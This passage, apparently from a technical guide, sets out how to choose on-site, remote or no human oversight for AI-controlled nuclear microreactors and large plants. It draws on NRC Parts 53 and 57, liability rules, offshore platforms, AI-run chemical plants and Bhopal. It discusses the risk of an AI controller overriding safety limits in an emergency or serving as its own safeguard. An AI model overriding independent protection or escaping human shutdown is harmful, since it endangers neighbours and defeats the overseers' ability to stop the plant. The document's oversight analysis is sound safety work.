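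Canada's search for a place to bury used nuclear fuel shows roughly how long this can take. The organisation responsible asked for volunteers in 2010, and 22 communities came forward. It chose a site in north-western Ontario in November 2024, after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both voted to continue. The First Nation agreed only to further studies and postponed its final decision. Fourteen years would be far too long for a microreactor, but communities could easily be given the same right to stop at each stage. A truck could take away a reactor that was delivered by truck, provided the owner has paid in advance for its removal and has somewhere to take the fuel.

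### Who is liable when no person took the decision

Compensation is less of a problem than it seems, because the main international conventions on nuclear liability require the licence holder to pay for the damage whether or not anyone was at fault. Victims don't have to find a person who made a mistake. The United States reaches a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires owners to carry insurance, caps their liability and lets the government cover part of the damage.

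The amounts may be too small, though. For reactors below 100 MW (electric), US rules require at most $74 million of private cover, and the government adds up to $500 million. That might be enough for one microreactor accident. If a bad update caused 1,000 accidents and the law treated them as a single incident, the combined cover would be about $574,000 per site. Part 57 also doesn't specify how the manufacturer, the builder and the operating company would divide the liability, as the attorneys general complain. An AI supplier would be a fourth party.

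Concentrating liability on the plant's owner helps victims but weakens the supplier's incentive to be careful. A European Union directive that applies from 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker must pay for the harm its defects cause. But the directive excludes nuclear accidents that the international conventions cover. An owner who wants the supplier to share the cost has to put that in the contract before buying the AI.

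Blame is harder to settle than payment. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the director of Chernobyl and two senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp, although the reactor's designers had known about a fault in its shutdown rods. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. Someone who watches 20 reactors from a remote centre but cannot run them could easily be blamed in the same way.

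People still make the important decisions about an unattended plant, but they make them earlier, when they choose the AI, approve an update or remove the operators. A regulator could require a named manager to sign for each decision. The plant would also need a record that the AI can't alter of every measurement, command and software version, because investigators would have no operator to ask after an accident.

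## Step 7: Set the level of human oversight

Steps 1 to 6 establish how bad the worst accident could be, whom it could reach and how far to trust the AI. The assessor then decides whether people should oversee the plant on site, remotely or not at all. Regulators already make a similar decision when they set the size of a plant's crew. In the United States, they are moving from a fixed crew size for every power reactor to one that depends on the hazard.

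### Large plants need a crew in the control room

The US rule 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets the minimum crew for a power reactor. While a plant with one reactor is running, every shift must have on site at least two operators and two senior operators, who may direct the others. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. These numbers don't depend on the reactor's power or on how much harm it could do.

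The 3,000 MW plant can easily afford this. At the wages used earlier, four posts add about 28 cents to the cost of each megawatt-hour. At the 10 MW microreactor, they would add about $100 to a projected cost of only $120.

According to the NRC, under the older rules a plant also can't change its output automatically in response to an outside signal. A US owner therefore couldn't connect a demand-following network like the one in Step 5 directly to the grid operator's computers.

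An owner can ask the NRC to accept a different crew. In 2021, after the US company NuScale had tested its crews in a simulator, the NRC's staff approved its plan to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room with three licensed operators. The plan uses far fewer people per reactor, but they are still at the plant.

### Part 53 asks whether anyone needs to act

Part 53, which the NRC completed in March 2026, bases operator licensing on what operators would have to do in an accident. The rule calls plants that need a person to act to limit the harm "interaction-dependent-mitigation facilities", and the NRC licenses their operators individually. For other plants, the rule creates the role of generally licensed reactor operator. A general licence covers a whole class of people, so nobody has to apply for one. The law firm Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors*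 (2026) describes this as reducing the need for site-specific operator licensing in defined circumstances.

In drafts of Part 53, the NRC also asked whether credible human errors could disable the safety features a plant relied on. That question matters even more when the controller is an AI, because the AI may still be able to harm a plant that doesn't need its help.

In principle, the 3,000 MW plant could use Part 53 too. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) that the rule applies to commercial nuclear plants in general, though it particularly suits designs with inherent safety features. But the owner of a large plant would have to show that cooling water keeps flowing for days without human help, which few existing plants could do.

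### What Part 57 means by autonomy

The NRC's proposed Part 57, for microreactors and similar plants, goes further and defines three ways of running a reactor without people beside it. The first two, remote monitoring and remote operation, match the two remote levels of oversight described earlier, and the control room may be outside the site boundary. In the third, autonomous operation, the reactor must run and stay safe in normal, abnormal and accident conditions "without reliance on human intervention, external command, or active control system input".

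This definition fits the 1986 tests at EBR-II, in which thermal expansion shut the reactor down. It doesn't fit an AI that turns control drums, because the AI is an active control system and its commands are inputs. Read literally, the definition would exclude even a simple automatic loop that holds the power steady.

Other parts of the notice are looser. In its list of the rule's main features, the NRC mentions design features for "autonomous performance of operations and safety functions", which software could provide. Its explanation of the definition refers to active equipment as well as inherent safety features. Part 57 would also let applicants supply their own definitions for most of its terms, without an exemption, if their safety analysis supports them. An applicant could therefore redefine autonomous operation to include AI control, and the NRC's reviewers would have to judge whether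 the analysis justified it.

The Atomic Energy Act, the law behind all these rules, requires the NRC to license any individual who manipulates a reactor's controls, meaning the mechanisms that directly change its reactivity or power. An AI isn't an individual, so it can't hold a licence. The NRC would probably have to treat it as equipment, like the automatic loops in present plants, and approve it as part of the design. That would be reasonable for a loop that makes small adjustments, but if the equipment made every decision, nobody would fill the operator's legal role.

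Owners could introduce AI control more easily through load following, in which a plant automatically changes its output to match demand. Part 57 would allow this if the owner had measures to stop changes in demand from endangering the reactor. The NRC's examples are automated control systems, automatic protective features, or a qualified person who watches continuously and can step in at once. Because only one of these might be required, an owner could offer the AI that follows demand as its own safeguard, since it is an automated control system. An assessor should insist on automatic protective features that are separate from the AI.

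### Who would run a Part 57 plant

Part 57 would divide plants by whether people have to act to keep the accident dose at the site boundary below the limit of 1 rem (10 mSv).

| | Operator-dependent plant | Operator-independent plant |
|---|---|---|
| Action needed to stay below 1 rem | Yes | No |
| Licence | The NRC licenses each operator | A general licence covers everyone who qualifies |
| Training | The NRC approves the programme | The NRC only inspects the programme |
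| Examination | The NRC approves each initial exam and decides who gets a licence | The owner runs the exams under a programme the NRC has approved |
| Medical check | Every two years | None |

Even an operator-independent plant would have operators. The owner would have to analyse their tasks, propose a staffing plan and get the NRC to approve it. The plan would become part of the operating licence, so the owner would need a licence amendment to remove staff later. Every plant would also need displays that let operators judge its condition in an emergency, and a way for them to shut the reactor down immediately.

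These requirements are hard to reconcile with the unattended level. They could fit a setup where someone monitors several reactors remotely and has a shutdown button for each. POWER Magazine reports that Part 57 could allow one licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet.

One operator may be enough when the reactors fail separately, but not when a bad update affects them all. The operator then has to deal with them in turn:

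longest wait = number of reactors × time needed for each ÷ number of operators

If a shared failure affects 20 reactors and one operator needs half an hour for each, the last reactor waits 10 hours. With 1,000 reactors, it waits three weeks. If the core stays safe on its own for a week, one operator could in theory deal with about 336 reactors, but only by working all week without sleep. A fleet's owner should therefore base the number of operators on the worst shared failure, not on an average day.

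The NRC doesn't expect operators at an operator-independent plant to perform any safety function, but it would still let them depart from the licence conditions in an emergency because it "cannot predict every possible scenario". Senior operators at today's plants have the same power. This unpredictability is a good reason to keep a person involved, but an owner shouldn't give the same power to an AI. Limits on the AI's commands protect people only if the AI can't override them when it concludes that there is an emergency.

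It is doubtful that these operators would be ready. The NRC recognises that a plant may run for very long periods without anyone needing to move the controls by hand, and a person's general licence would remain valid throughout. The owner would need a programme to keep operators in practice, but wouldn't have to provide a full simulator. This is a more extreme form of the problem Bainbridge described in 1983, that operators lose skills they rarely use.

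### Other safeguards that depend on the same dose

Part 57 would relax several other rules for low-consequence plants. For example, the owner could write its own fitness-for-duty programme if the plant needs no operator action to keep the dose below 1 rem, or if no credible operator or maintenance error could push the dose above that level (see Step 1).

The wording leaves a gap because a plant has to meet only one of the two conditions. Suppose a reactor cools itself without help, but an operator could still cause a large release by pulling the rods out too far. The plant meets the first condition, so the owner could choose its own rules for checking whether that operator is drunk. The definition of an operator-independent plant has the same gap, because it depends only on whether people need to help. For an AI-run plant, the NRC could close the gap by requiring both conditions and applying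 the second to every command the AI can send. The NRC has asked the public how to decide whether an error is credible, so it may still change this part.

Owners who don't qualify could use a lighter version of the existing programme, designed partly for remote sites. The NRC warns that small, isolated crews are prone to groupthink and may not report one another, and suggests that people elsewhere could observe these crews by video. Moving people away from the reactor could therefore improve oversight for some purposes.

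Cybersecurity requirements would depend on the possible consequences of an attack. That makes sense for a single plant but could leave a fleet poorly protected. If an attack on one microreactor would do little harm, the rules might require only light protection at each plant, even though the same attack could reach a thousand of them.

The NRC also expects to rely on targeted inspections at these plants, rather than station a full-time inspector there as it does at large plants.

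Each of these changes is reasonable if the worst accident really is small. But the site boundary and the emergency plan already depend on the same source term (Step 2), and the operators' licences and much of the security would now depend on it too. One large error in the source term could make all these protections too weak at once, much like a common-cause failure in equipment. A regulator could reduce the danger by keeping one or two safeguards whatever the calculated dose, such as continuous remote monitoring and an alarm for the neighbours.

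### The argument over Part 57

The NRC published the proposal on 1 May 2026, presented it at an online meeting on 20 May and took comments until 15 June. The NRC called remote and autonomous operation a "paradigm shift" and asked whether it should allow it at all for plants where an accident would have low consequences, and if so, with what extra requirements. *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, suggested that companies consider answering.

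Part 57 was still a proposal in late October, and no final version appears to have followed by early December, despite a 23 November deadline, so the details here may still change. The NRC proposed that the rule take effect 30 days after publication.

Supporters think the present rules require protection that small reactors don't need. The Breakthrough Institute argues that a licensing system built for large reactors may add cost and delay without a matching gain in safety. It notes that Part 57 builds on decades of experience with research reactors. According to the NRC, several people and groups it consulted asked for an approach like the one it uses for research reactors, provided the owner shows that an accident would cause only a low dose at the site boundary.

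There is also a practical argument against staffing every plant. The NRC assumes 2,235 applicants over 40 years in its cost estimates. If each ran a single plant with one post filled around the clock, they would need about 11,000 licensed people, three times as many as US power reactors have now. Even if owners could afford them, training that many people for jobs in which almost nothing happens would be a poor use of their time.

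Research reactors support only part of this case, since they have licensed operators. No commercial microreactor was running anywhere in the world when the draft came out, according to Canary Media, so nobody knows how often one would need help. The Breakthrough Institute thinks the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation are among the details that will decide whether Part 57 matches regulation to risk or "simply creates a new set of boundary problems".

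Ten state attorneys general, including those of New Mexico and California, criticised the proposal in June. They worry that a design defect could spread to many plants and that nobody knows how the companies involved would share liability (see Step 6). Removing operators and resident inspectors adds to the worry about defects, because they are the people most likely to notice an odd noise or a small leak.

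Owners can find some faults sooner by running many identical plants, provided that sensors can detect the faults and they appear at different times. A fault that appears once in 50 years at one plant would appear about twice a year among 100 identical ones, and Part 57 would require owners to learn from operating experience. But this doesn't help with a fault that stays hidden until the same storm or software update exposes it at every plant.

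The critics have a good case for delaying the most permissive arrangements, but a weaker one for keeping a full crew at every small reactor. An owner could run the first plants with staff on site, record every time the staff had to act, and withdraw them only if the record supported it. The staffing plan would make this fairly easy to enforce, since the NRC would have to approve each withdrawal.

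### Britain and Canada

Britain sets no fixed number of operators. The standard licence for a nuclear site requires the owner to show that it has enough capable people. It also requires suitably qualified and experienced people to control and supervise any operation that may affect safety. A remote crew could probably meet that condition, but an unattended plant would meet it only on a very loose reading. The owner would have to argue that approving the software in advance counts as supervising the plant, or persuade ONR to change the condition.

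Under ONR's principles, safety systems should also start automatically and need no human help for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes, because people are too slow. This agrees well with the handbook figures in Step 4, where a crew's chance of a wrong diagnosis falls to about 1% after half an hour. Removing operators therefore changes little in the first half-hour of an accident and matters much more afterwards.

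Canada requires owners to ensure that enough qualified workers are present to run a plant safely. The owner works out the minimum crew from the most demanding events the plant might face, and tests that crew in exercises. The word "present" could be an obstacle to remote operation, but the regulator has allowed a small exception.

SLOWPOKE-2 is a Canadian research reactor that produces about 20 kW of heat. Its owners have been allowed to leave it running for hours with nobody in the room, while alarms go to someone elsewhere. The permission is based on the reactor's physics. Its builders limited the spare reactivity to about 0.4%, below the 0.65% margin that delayed neutrons provide in ordinary uranium fuel. If the single control rod came all the way out, the core would warm up, and the warming would limit its power. A day after shutdown, the core gives off less than 100 watts of heat.

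SLOWPOKE-2 is a useful precedent for remote monitoring because its safety doesn't depend on who or what moves the rod. But the example microreactor is 500 times as powerful, so its owner would have to show that the same kind of limit works in a much larger core.

### A decision table

None of these rules was written for an AI that runs the whole plant. The table below is one way to fill the gap. It uses four inputs:

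- **Bounding dose:** The highest dose at the site boundary if the AI does its worst, counting only protection that it can't reach.
- **Time before damage:** How long the fuel and its barriers stay intact if nobody helps.
- **Protection:** Whether the protection is separate from the AI. It isn't separate if the two share a sensor, power supply, network or update channel, or if the AI can put the core into a state in which the protection fails.
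- **Communications:** How long the data link could be down. The longest outage matters more than the average. A link that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, and all nine could come in one storm.

The assessor starts at the top and stops at the first row whose conditions the plant meets in full.

| Bounding dose | Time before damage | Protection | Communications | Level |
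|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 mSv | No damage, however long nobody comes | Separate, and no software can change it | None needed | Unattended |
| Up to 10 mSv | At least twice a repair crew's longest journey | Separate | The plant reports regularly, and silence counts as an alarm | Remotely monitored |
| Up to 250 mSv | Longer than the longest outage plus the crew's longest journey | Separate | Two different links, and the plant makes itself safe if both fail | Remotely operated |
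| Any other case | | | | Attended |

The dose limits come from figures that regulators already use. The 10 mSv limit is Part 57's accident limit and the dose at which US authorities begin to consider sheltering or evacuating people, so the neighbours shouldn't need emergency help below it. The limit for an unattended plant is a tenth of that because nobody would be watching if the source term proved wrong. The 250 mSv limit is the 25 rem that the NRC uses to compare sites. A regulator could reasonably choose other numbers.

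The remotely monitored level needs more time than the remotely operated one because the people watching can't slow the accident. They can only send a crew, which may arrive late and then need days to make repairs.

A plant near many people also stays attended if its bounding accident could eventually kill 100 or more, whatever the dose at the plant's boundary. Suppose the nearest homes in a city are 4 km from the plant and a release gives people there 250 mSv. By the figures in Step 2, the total dose would be about 4,600 Sv, enough to cause about 230 deaths.

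The AI must also meet the limits in Steps 3 and 5 at every level of oversight. A crew on site doesn't make a poor AI acceptable, because people are slow to notice when a system that usually works has gone wrong. If the AI can't meet the limits, the operators should run the plant themselves and use the AI only for advice.

### The two Earth plants

**The 3,000 MW plant near a city** is classed as attended. If its AI could melt the core and open the containment, and 1% of the iodine escaped, a person 400 metres away would receive about 80 Sv. Without cooling water, the fuel could be exposed in a little over two hours. A better data link or a more capable AI wouldn't change the result, because neither makes the worst accident smaller.

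Better protection could change this result. Westinghouse designed its 3,400 MW (thermal) AP1000 reactor to cool itself for 72 hours without power or operators. If the example plant had similar cooling, and the AI could neither block it nor open the containment, the time before damage would grow from hours to days. The bounding dose might also fall below 250 mSv, but only if no more than about one part in 32,000 of the iodine could escape. The table would then allow remote operation. The owner would have to prove all this for the whole cooling system and show that a crew could arrive in time to refill the water tanks. Until then, an AI could adjust the power within fixed limits while the crew kept control of the cooling and containment.

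**The 10 MW microreactor on a remote site** qualifies for remote monitoring, provided its source term is right and its protection is separate. Its bounding dose is 10 mSv at 400 metres. Even if no heat could escape, the fuel would take nearly two weeks to reach 1,600°C, about twice as long as a crew would take to arrive if bad weather delayed it for a week. The nearby steel would need to last as long as the fuel, or enough heat would have to escape to protect it. If the people monitoring the plant only observe it, it is operating fully autonomously. A shutdown button, which Part 57 would require, does no harm as long as safety never depends on someone pressing it.

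The dose is the input most likely to change this result. If ten times as much iodine escaped, the dose would be 100 mSv and the plant would need remote operators. If a hundred times as much escaped, the dose would be 1 Sv and the plant would need a crew on site. The owner should therefore pay for fuel testing before paying for a better AI. If a crew might need ten days to arrive, the plant would also no longer qualify for remote monitoring, but it could still qualify for remote operation if the link was never down for more than about three days.

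Moving the boundary out to nearly 2 km would reduce the dose to 1 mSv, and slightly more distance could let the plant meet the dose condition for running unattended. The plant would also have to shed its decay heat indefinitely. However, dropping the monitoring would save the owner little, because one person can watch many reactors and somebody would still have to notice a thief or a loss of heating in a village.

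**The same microreactor on an industrial site** needs remote operators if people work 100 metres away, because those workers could receive nearly 150 mSv. A repair crew would have a short journey, but that doesn't make up for the possible dose. To qualify for remote monitoring instead, the owner would have to show that no more than about 1/45,000 of the iodine could escape, or keep people at least 400 metres away.

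## Chemical plants and offshore platforms that already run without operators

Oil companies have run platforms with nobody on board since at least the early 1980s, and since 2022 AI has controlled parts of several chemical plants and refineries. None of these facilities is fully autonomous, because people operate the platforms remotely and crews watch the AI. But their operating records make them a useful test of the method.

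### Platforms that people only visit

A wellhead platform holds the valves on top of oil or gas wells and pipes whatever comes up to a larger platform, its host. Nielsen (2016), in *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms*, a report for the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, counted 148 unmanned platforms among 590 in UK waters and over 1,000 in the US part of the Gulf of Mexico. "Unmanned" covers a wide range:

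| Platform | Typical visits | Hours people work on board per year |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, with a helideck and some processing | Once a week to almost daily | Not estimated |
| Simple, with a helideck | Every 2 to 4 weeks | 5,000 to 6,000 |
| Simple, reached by boat | Every 3 to 5 weeks | 1,500 to 3,000 |
| Minimal, with no crane or shelter | Every 6 months to 2 years | Under 500 |

Ordinary automation runs these platforms, not AI. Operators on the host can shut them down remotely. If equipment on board triggers a shutdown, someone may have to travel out to reset the platform, although cameras let operators reset some minimal platforms from the host. The simpler platforms detect fire with a pressurised tube fitted with plugs. If a plug melts, the pressure drops and the valves close without a person or a computer.

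Oseberg H, in the Norwegian part of the North Sea, is one of the most advanced unmanned platforms. Operators run it from a control room 8 km away, which puts it at the remotely operated level. Offshore's *Unmanned Oseberg wellhead platform engineered for 25-year lifespan* describes how its designers left out processing equipment and used corrosion-resistant alloys so that it would need little maintenance. Its owner planned only one or two maintenance campaigns a year, according to Equinor's *Production start at Oseberg Vestflanken 2*.

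Removing people lowers the risk on a platform because the crew are nearly the only people an explosion can kill. When the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers died, but nobody on land was in danger. A crew of 20 living on a platform all year spends about 175,000 person-hours there, at least 350 times the fewer than 500 a year that people spend on a minimal platform. Even if maintenance made a fire ten times as likely while people were on board, the expected number of deaths from fire would still be at least 35 times lower on the minimal platform.

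Most of the remaining risk comes from the visits. On 30 May 2025, 18 people were working on Oseberg H when the gangway to their support vessel lost hydraulic pressure, according to Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator. The gangway was their main escape route, so a rescue helicopter flew them off, and the platform was shut down. Nobody was hurt. The gangway failed again on 28 October, and Havtil traced both failures to burst hydraulic hoses.

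Nielsen found that unmanned platforms in Danish waters had reported no injuries serious enough to keep anyone off work, but people worked few hours on them. Oil companies typically report about one such injury or fewer per million hours worked. If Denmark's 14 unmanned platforms each needed 2,000 hours of work a year, they would take about 36 years to reach a million hours. The record supports sending fewer people, but it doesn't show that an hour on an unmanned platform is safer than an hour on a manned one.

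Extra safety equipment can increase the danger, because somebody has to visit to check it. Nielsen therefore recommends keeping fire and gas systems to a minimum. Most of the simpler platforms also use one computer for well control, fire detection and emergency shutdown, so their protection isn't separate from well control by the test in Step 7. That may be tolerable where nobody is usually present and melting plugs can close the valves without the computer, but it would be a poor model for a plant with neighbours.

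Removing the crew also does not reduce the size of an oil spill. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. To limit that kind of harm, a platform needs valves that close automatically, whether or not anyone is on board.

### AI at the valves of chemical plants

The best-documented case of AI control is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column separates butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Changes in the weather disturbed the column too much for ordinary control loops to correct, so operators had to set two valves by hand.

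The column's owner at the time, JSR, let an AI set those valves for 35 days in January and February 2022. Yokogawa (2022), the Japanese control-equipment company that supplied the AI, describes how the two companies prepared it. The AI first learned by trial and error in a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked its decisions against past operating records, including how it would have responded to past problems. Next, it proposed valve settings for the real column, and operators entered them by hand. The AI moved the valves itself only after that.

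The companies kept the existing interlocks, which block unsafe actions, and the emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. They also had a plan for a fault in the AI. During the 35 days, people only had to monitor the column, and all its output was fit for sale. The operators were nervous at first. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a manager recalls that several phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

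Yokogawa (2023) reports that an improved version took over in April 2022 and that the new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted it after almost a year of operation. It holds the liquid level within 5% of its target and has cut steam use by 40%. Staff can still switch it off and return to normal control.

The trial provides good evidence that the AI saves steam, but very little about rare accidents. One member of staff said the AI was 100% reliable. By the rule in Step 5, however, even if the AI made no dangerous mistakes in 35 days, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that it makes them no more than about once every 12 days. A year without one would lower that limit to about once every four months.

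AI also runs larger units in Japan. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) reports that the company's AI ran a butadiene unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery for two days that year. The AI has run the unit continuously since January 2023. A year later, ENEOS gave a similar system control of a unit that distils crude oil, where it monitors 24 key quantities and adjusts 13 valves at once. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) reports that the AI kept the unit steadier than manual operation did, even when the refinery switched from one crude oil to another. The announcement doesn't describe the unit's safety systems.

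In October 2025, several AI agents began controlling the removal of acid gas at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Acid gas is a more dangerous material because it typically includes poisonous hydrogen sulphide. In early results, the process used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gas) and about 5% less electricity, and it needed far less manual intervention, according to Yokogawa (2025). Engineers connected the agents through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied.

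AI control is also becoming an ordinary product. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes earlier projects in which the AI ran on its own station above the plant's control system and sent commands over a data link. Yokogawa (2026) made AI functions a standard part of its main control system from 19 November 2026. That should make AI cheaper to install. But if an owner runs the AI and the ordinary control loops on the same hardware, one fault could stop both, so the loops would no longer be a dependable fallback.

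Honeywell, a US competitor, is targeting the harder part of the operator's job, handling abnormal situations. *Honeywell Introduces Experion Cognition to Deliver Autonomous Control Room Operations* (2026), a company announcement, describes a live trial at a petrochemical plant in Abu Dhabi. In several pilots, the system predicted problems an average of five to ten minutes before the alarms. That extra time could matter a lot, because by the handbook figures in Step 4, having 30 minutes instead of 20 cuts a crew's chance of a failed diagnosis from 10% to 1%. However, Honeywell also expects the system to let each operator look after more equipment, which could offset some of the benefit.

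### How much credit a controller gets

Chemical engineers have a standard way to decide how much protection a controller needs, called layers-of-protection analysis. The analyst takes one cause and one accident it could lead to, such as a failed controller that lets a vessel burst. The analyst then estimates how often the cause occurs and lists the protections that could stop the accident. Each one counts as a layer only if it could prevent the accident by itself, shares nothing with the cause or the other layers, and is open to testing. The result is a multiplication:

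accident frequency = frequency of the cause × chance that layer 1 fails × chance that layer 2 fails × …

Suppose the controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and the owner will tolerate a burst vessel once in 100,000 years. The controller would fail 10,000 times in that period, so the layers together may fail only once in 10,000 demands. The table shows one way to achieve this with operators and one without, using typical values.

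| Layer | Chance of failure with operators | Chance of failure without operators |
|---|---|---|
| Operator responds to a separate alarm | 1 in 10 | No operator |
| Pressure relief valve | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Automatic shutdown system | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| All layers together | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

In this calculation, the operator reduces the risk by a factor of ten, and the owner can get the same reduction from a better shutdown system. Equipment provides most of the protection in either case. But the calculation leaves out accidents that the analyst didn't list, which are often the ones where people are most useful.

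IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, limits how much an owner can rely on an ordinary controller, meaning one not built to the standard's own safety requirements. However good the controller's record, the owner must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If a separate ordinary controller serves as a layer of protection, the owner may assume that it stops at most nine out of ten accidents. When an ordinary controller causes the problem, the owner may count at most one other ordinary controller as a layer of protection.

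This limit suits AI well, because the proof depends on the other layers, as in Step 5. Showing by testing that an AI has no more than even one dangerous failure in ten years would take 30 failure-free years. The three Japanese units would have had fewer than 12 years of AI operation between them by December 2026, even if they had run without a break, and they use different AIs. An assessor might therefore assume a worse figure for a new AI, such as one dangerous failure a year. The other layers would then have to be ten times as reliable.

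Equipment shared by the AI and the shutdown system can invalidate the calculation, as it can at a reactor. If one in ten of the AI's dangerous failures came from a sensor that the shutdown system also used, the vessel without operators would burst about once in 9,000 years instead of once in 100,000.

Long gaps between visits weaken the protection too. A shutdown valve can be stuck for months without anyone noticing, because it normally doesn't move. On average:

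chance that the valve is stuck = failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

If a valve sticks once in 100 years and is tested every year, the chance that it is stuck when needed is one in 200. Testing every two years raises the chance to one in 100, which is just low enough for the shutdown system in the table. Testing every five years raises it to one in 40, and the vessel would burst about once in 40,000 years. An unattended plant therefore needs protection that can test itself or that somebody can test remotely.

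The analysis also needs Step 1's rule that any combination of the AI's commands counts as one possible cause. Engineers normally size a relief valve for the worst single failure. If the AI at Kawasaki put all 13 of its valves in the wrong position, a relief valve might be too small even if it worked perfectly.

### Bhopal

The accident at Bhopal in India shows what can happen when a plant stores a lot of toxic material near many people and its protections don't work. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank holding about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous liquid used to make pesticides. The two reacted and gave off heat, which sped up the reaction until most of the tank's contents boiled out over the city.

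The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the tank cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. Managers had shut down the refrigeration months earlier. Workers had disconnected the flare to replace a corroded pipe, and the scrubber was on standby and far too small for such a release. If each layer had failed independently only once in ten demands, all three would have failed together once in 1,000. With all of them out of action, the chance that all three would fail was close to 100%, and a better controller could have done little by then.

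Official counts range from about 3,800 to more than 5,000 deaths, while some estimates exceed 15,000. Over half a million people were injured. The owner, Union Carbide, blamed sabotage, and others blamed careless pipe washing, but the protections should have worked however the water got in.

The plume formula in Step 2 shows why so many people were in danger. If 40 tonnes escaped steadily over two hours on the calm night described there, each cubic metre of air 4 km from the plant would contain about 100 milligrams of the gas, 15 times the level that US authorities consider immediately dangerous to life. The real gas was heavier than air and stayed near the ground, where crowded settlements began just across the road from the plant.

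An assessor following the method would have classed this plant as attended, but operators alone wouldn't have made it safe. The best remedy was to store much less of the chemical, because it was only an intermediate in making the pesticide. For an AI-run plant, Bhopal also supports a strict rule against operating while a protection is out of service. Separate equipment should enforce that rule, since the people or software responsible for production have a reason to keep the plant running.

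### Controlling who lives nearby

European law addresses the danger to neighbours through the Seveso directives, named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The current directive, from 2012, covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous substances. Holding 150 kg of methyl isocyanate puts a site under the strictest requirements, and the tank at Bhopal held more than 250 times that amount.

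The directive requires governments to consider major accidents when they plan land use. They must control where new plants go, how existing plants change, and what people build nearby. The long-term aim is to keep suitable distances between hazardous sites and homes, public places and main roads. The directive doesn't set these distances. Germany mostly bases them on the harm an assumed release would cause, and the Netherlands mainly on the yearly risk of death.

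Britain has kept its version of these rules since leaving the European Union. HSE sets as many as three zones around a site, typically based on the yearly chance that a person there would receive a dangerous dose. Such a dose would severely distress almost everyone and might kill the most vulnerable.

| Zone | Chance of a dangerous dose per year at the outer edge | New buildings that HSE would usually not oppose |
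|---|---|---|
| Inner | 10 in a million | Most workplaces |
| Middle | 1 in a million | Also small groups of homes |
| Outer | 0.3 in a million | Also larger housing estates and smaller schools |

HSE would usually oppose a large hospital or a stadium in any of the three zones. Its approach is more precise than a single limit on population density because HSE considers how easily people could escape as well as how many there are.

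If an AI runs the plant, it matters whether the zones around it are based on risk or on consequences. Suppose the owner persuades the regulator that the AI makes every accident ten times rarer. The inner zone would shrink to the area where the old estimate was above 100 in a million, and developers could build homes in the rest of the old zone. If the owner was wrong, the AI could be replaced within weeks, but the homes would stay. Until the AI has a long record, it is safer to base the distance on the size of the release, which does not depend on that record.

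### What carries over to reactors

The directive doesn't cover radiation hazards, but its rules on later building nearby would suit reactors. A regulator might approve an unattended microreactor because only a dozen people live nearby, and then a new mine could bring a thousand more. The approval should either prevent such growth or require the owner to bring back remote operators when it happens.

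The limit on a controller's credit applies to reactors almost unchanged, since a different argument in Step 5 leads to the same conclusion. The lessons about testing and visits also apply almost unchanged. The owner of an unattended reactor should design out maintenance from the start, as the designers of Oseberg H did, and expect some of the greatest risks when people arrive to open, repair or refuel the plant.

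Removing the crew from an offshore platform lowers the risk because the crew are most of the people in danger. This argument applies only weakly to nuclear plants. At the 3,000 MW plant near a city, the neighbours far outnumber the crew, and removing the crew leaves the neighbours with less help in an accident.

Reactors also differ from these plants in what happens after shutdown. When the valves on a wellhead platform close, they cut off the oil and gas that could feed a fire, and the platform can wait months for a repair. A distillation column cools down once its steam is off. A reactor keeps producing decay heat after shutdown, so a safe record of shutting down platforms is weak evidence that an unattended reactor could keep itself cool.

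Some chemicals, like reactor fuel, still need protection after production stops. Bhopal had stopped making methyl isocyanate about six weeks before the accident, but the liquid was still stored there. In 2017 floods from Hurricane Harvey cut the power to a plant in Crosby, Texas, that stored organic peroxides, which can catch fire if they get warm. The last workers had to leave, the refrigeration failed, and the peroxides burned over several days. More than 200 neighbours had to evacuate. A plant with materials like these needs passive cooling, or a stock small enough to burn harmlessly, before its operators can sensibly leave it unattended. A reactor's owner can rely only on passive cooling, because a reactor can't run without making radioactive fragments.

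Chemical and nuclear accidents can both contaminate their surroundings, and the difference is mainly one of degree. Methyl isocyanate breaks down when it reacts with water, and the cloud over Bhopal had largely gone by the next day, although waste from the factory still pollutes the groundwater. Dioxin at Seveso lasted much longer, and the authorities had to remove topsoil and demolish homes. Many chemical accidents leave the land usable, whereas a large release of caesium can close it for decades. A distance that protects people from a passing toxic cloud may therefore be too short for a reactor, even if the immediate danger to the nearest person is the same.

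## Remote reactors and reactors in space

In the 1950s the US Army began developing small reactors for places where fuel was hard to deliver, such as radar stations in the Arctic. It built one of the prototypes, SL-1, in the Idaho desert about 65 km west of Idaho Falls. SL-1 produced up to 3 MW of heat, less than a third as much as the example microreactor.

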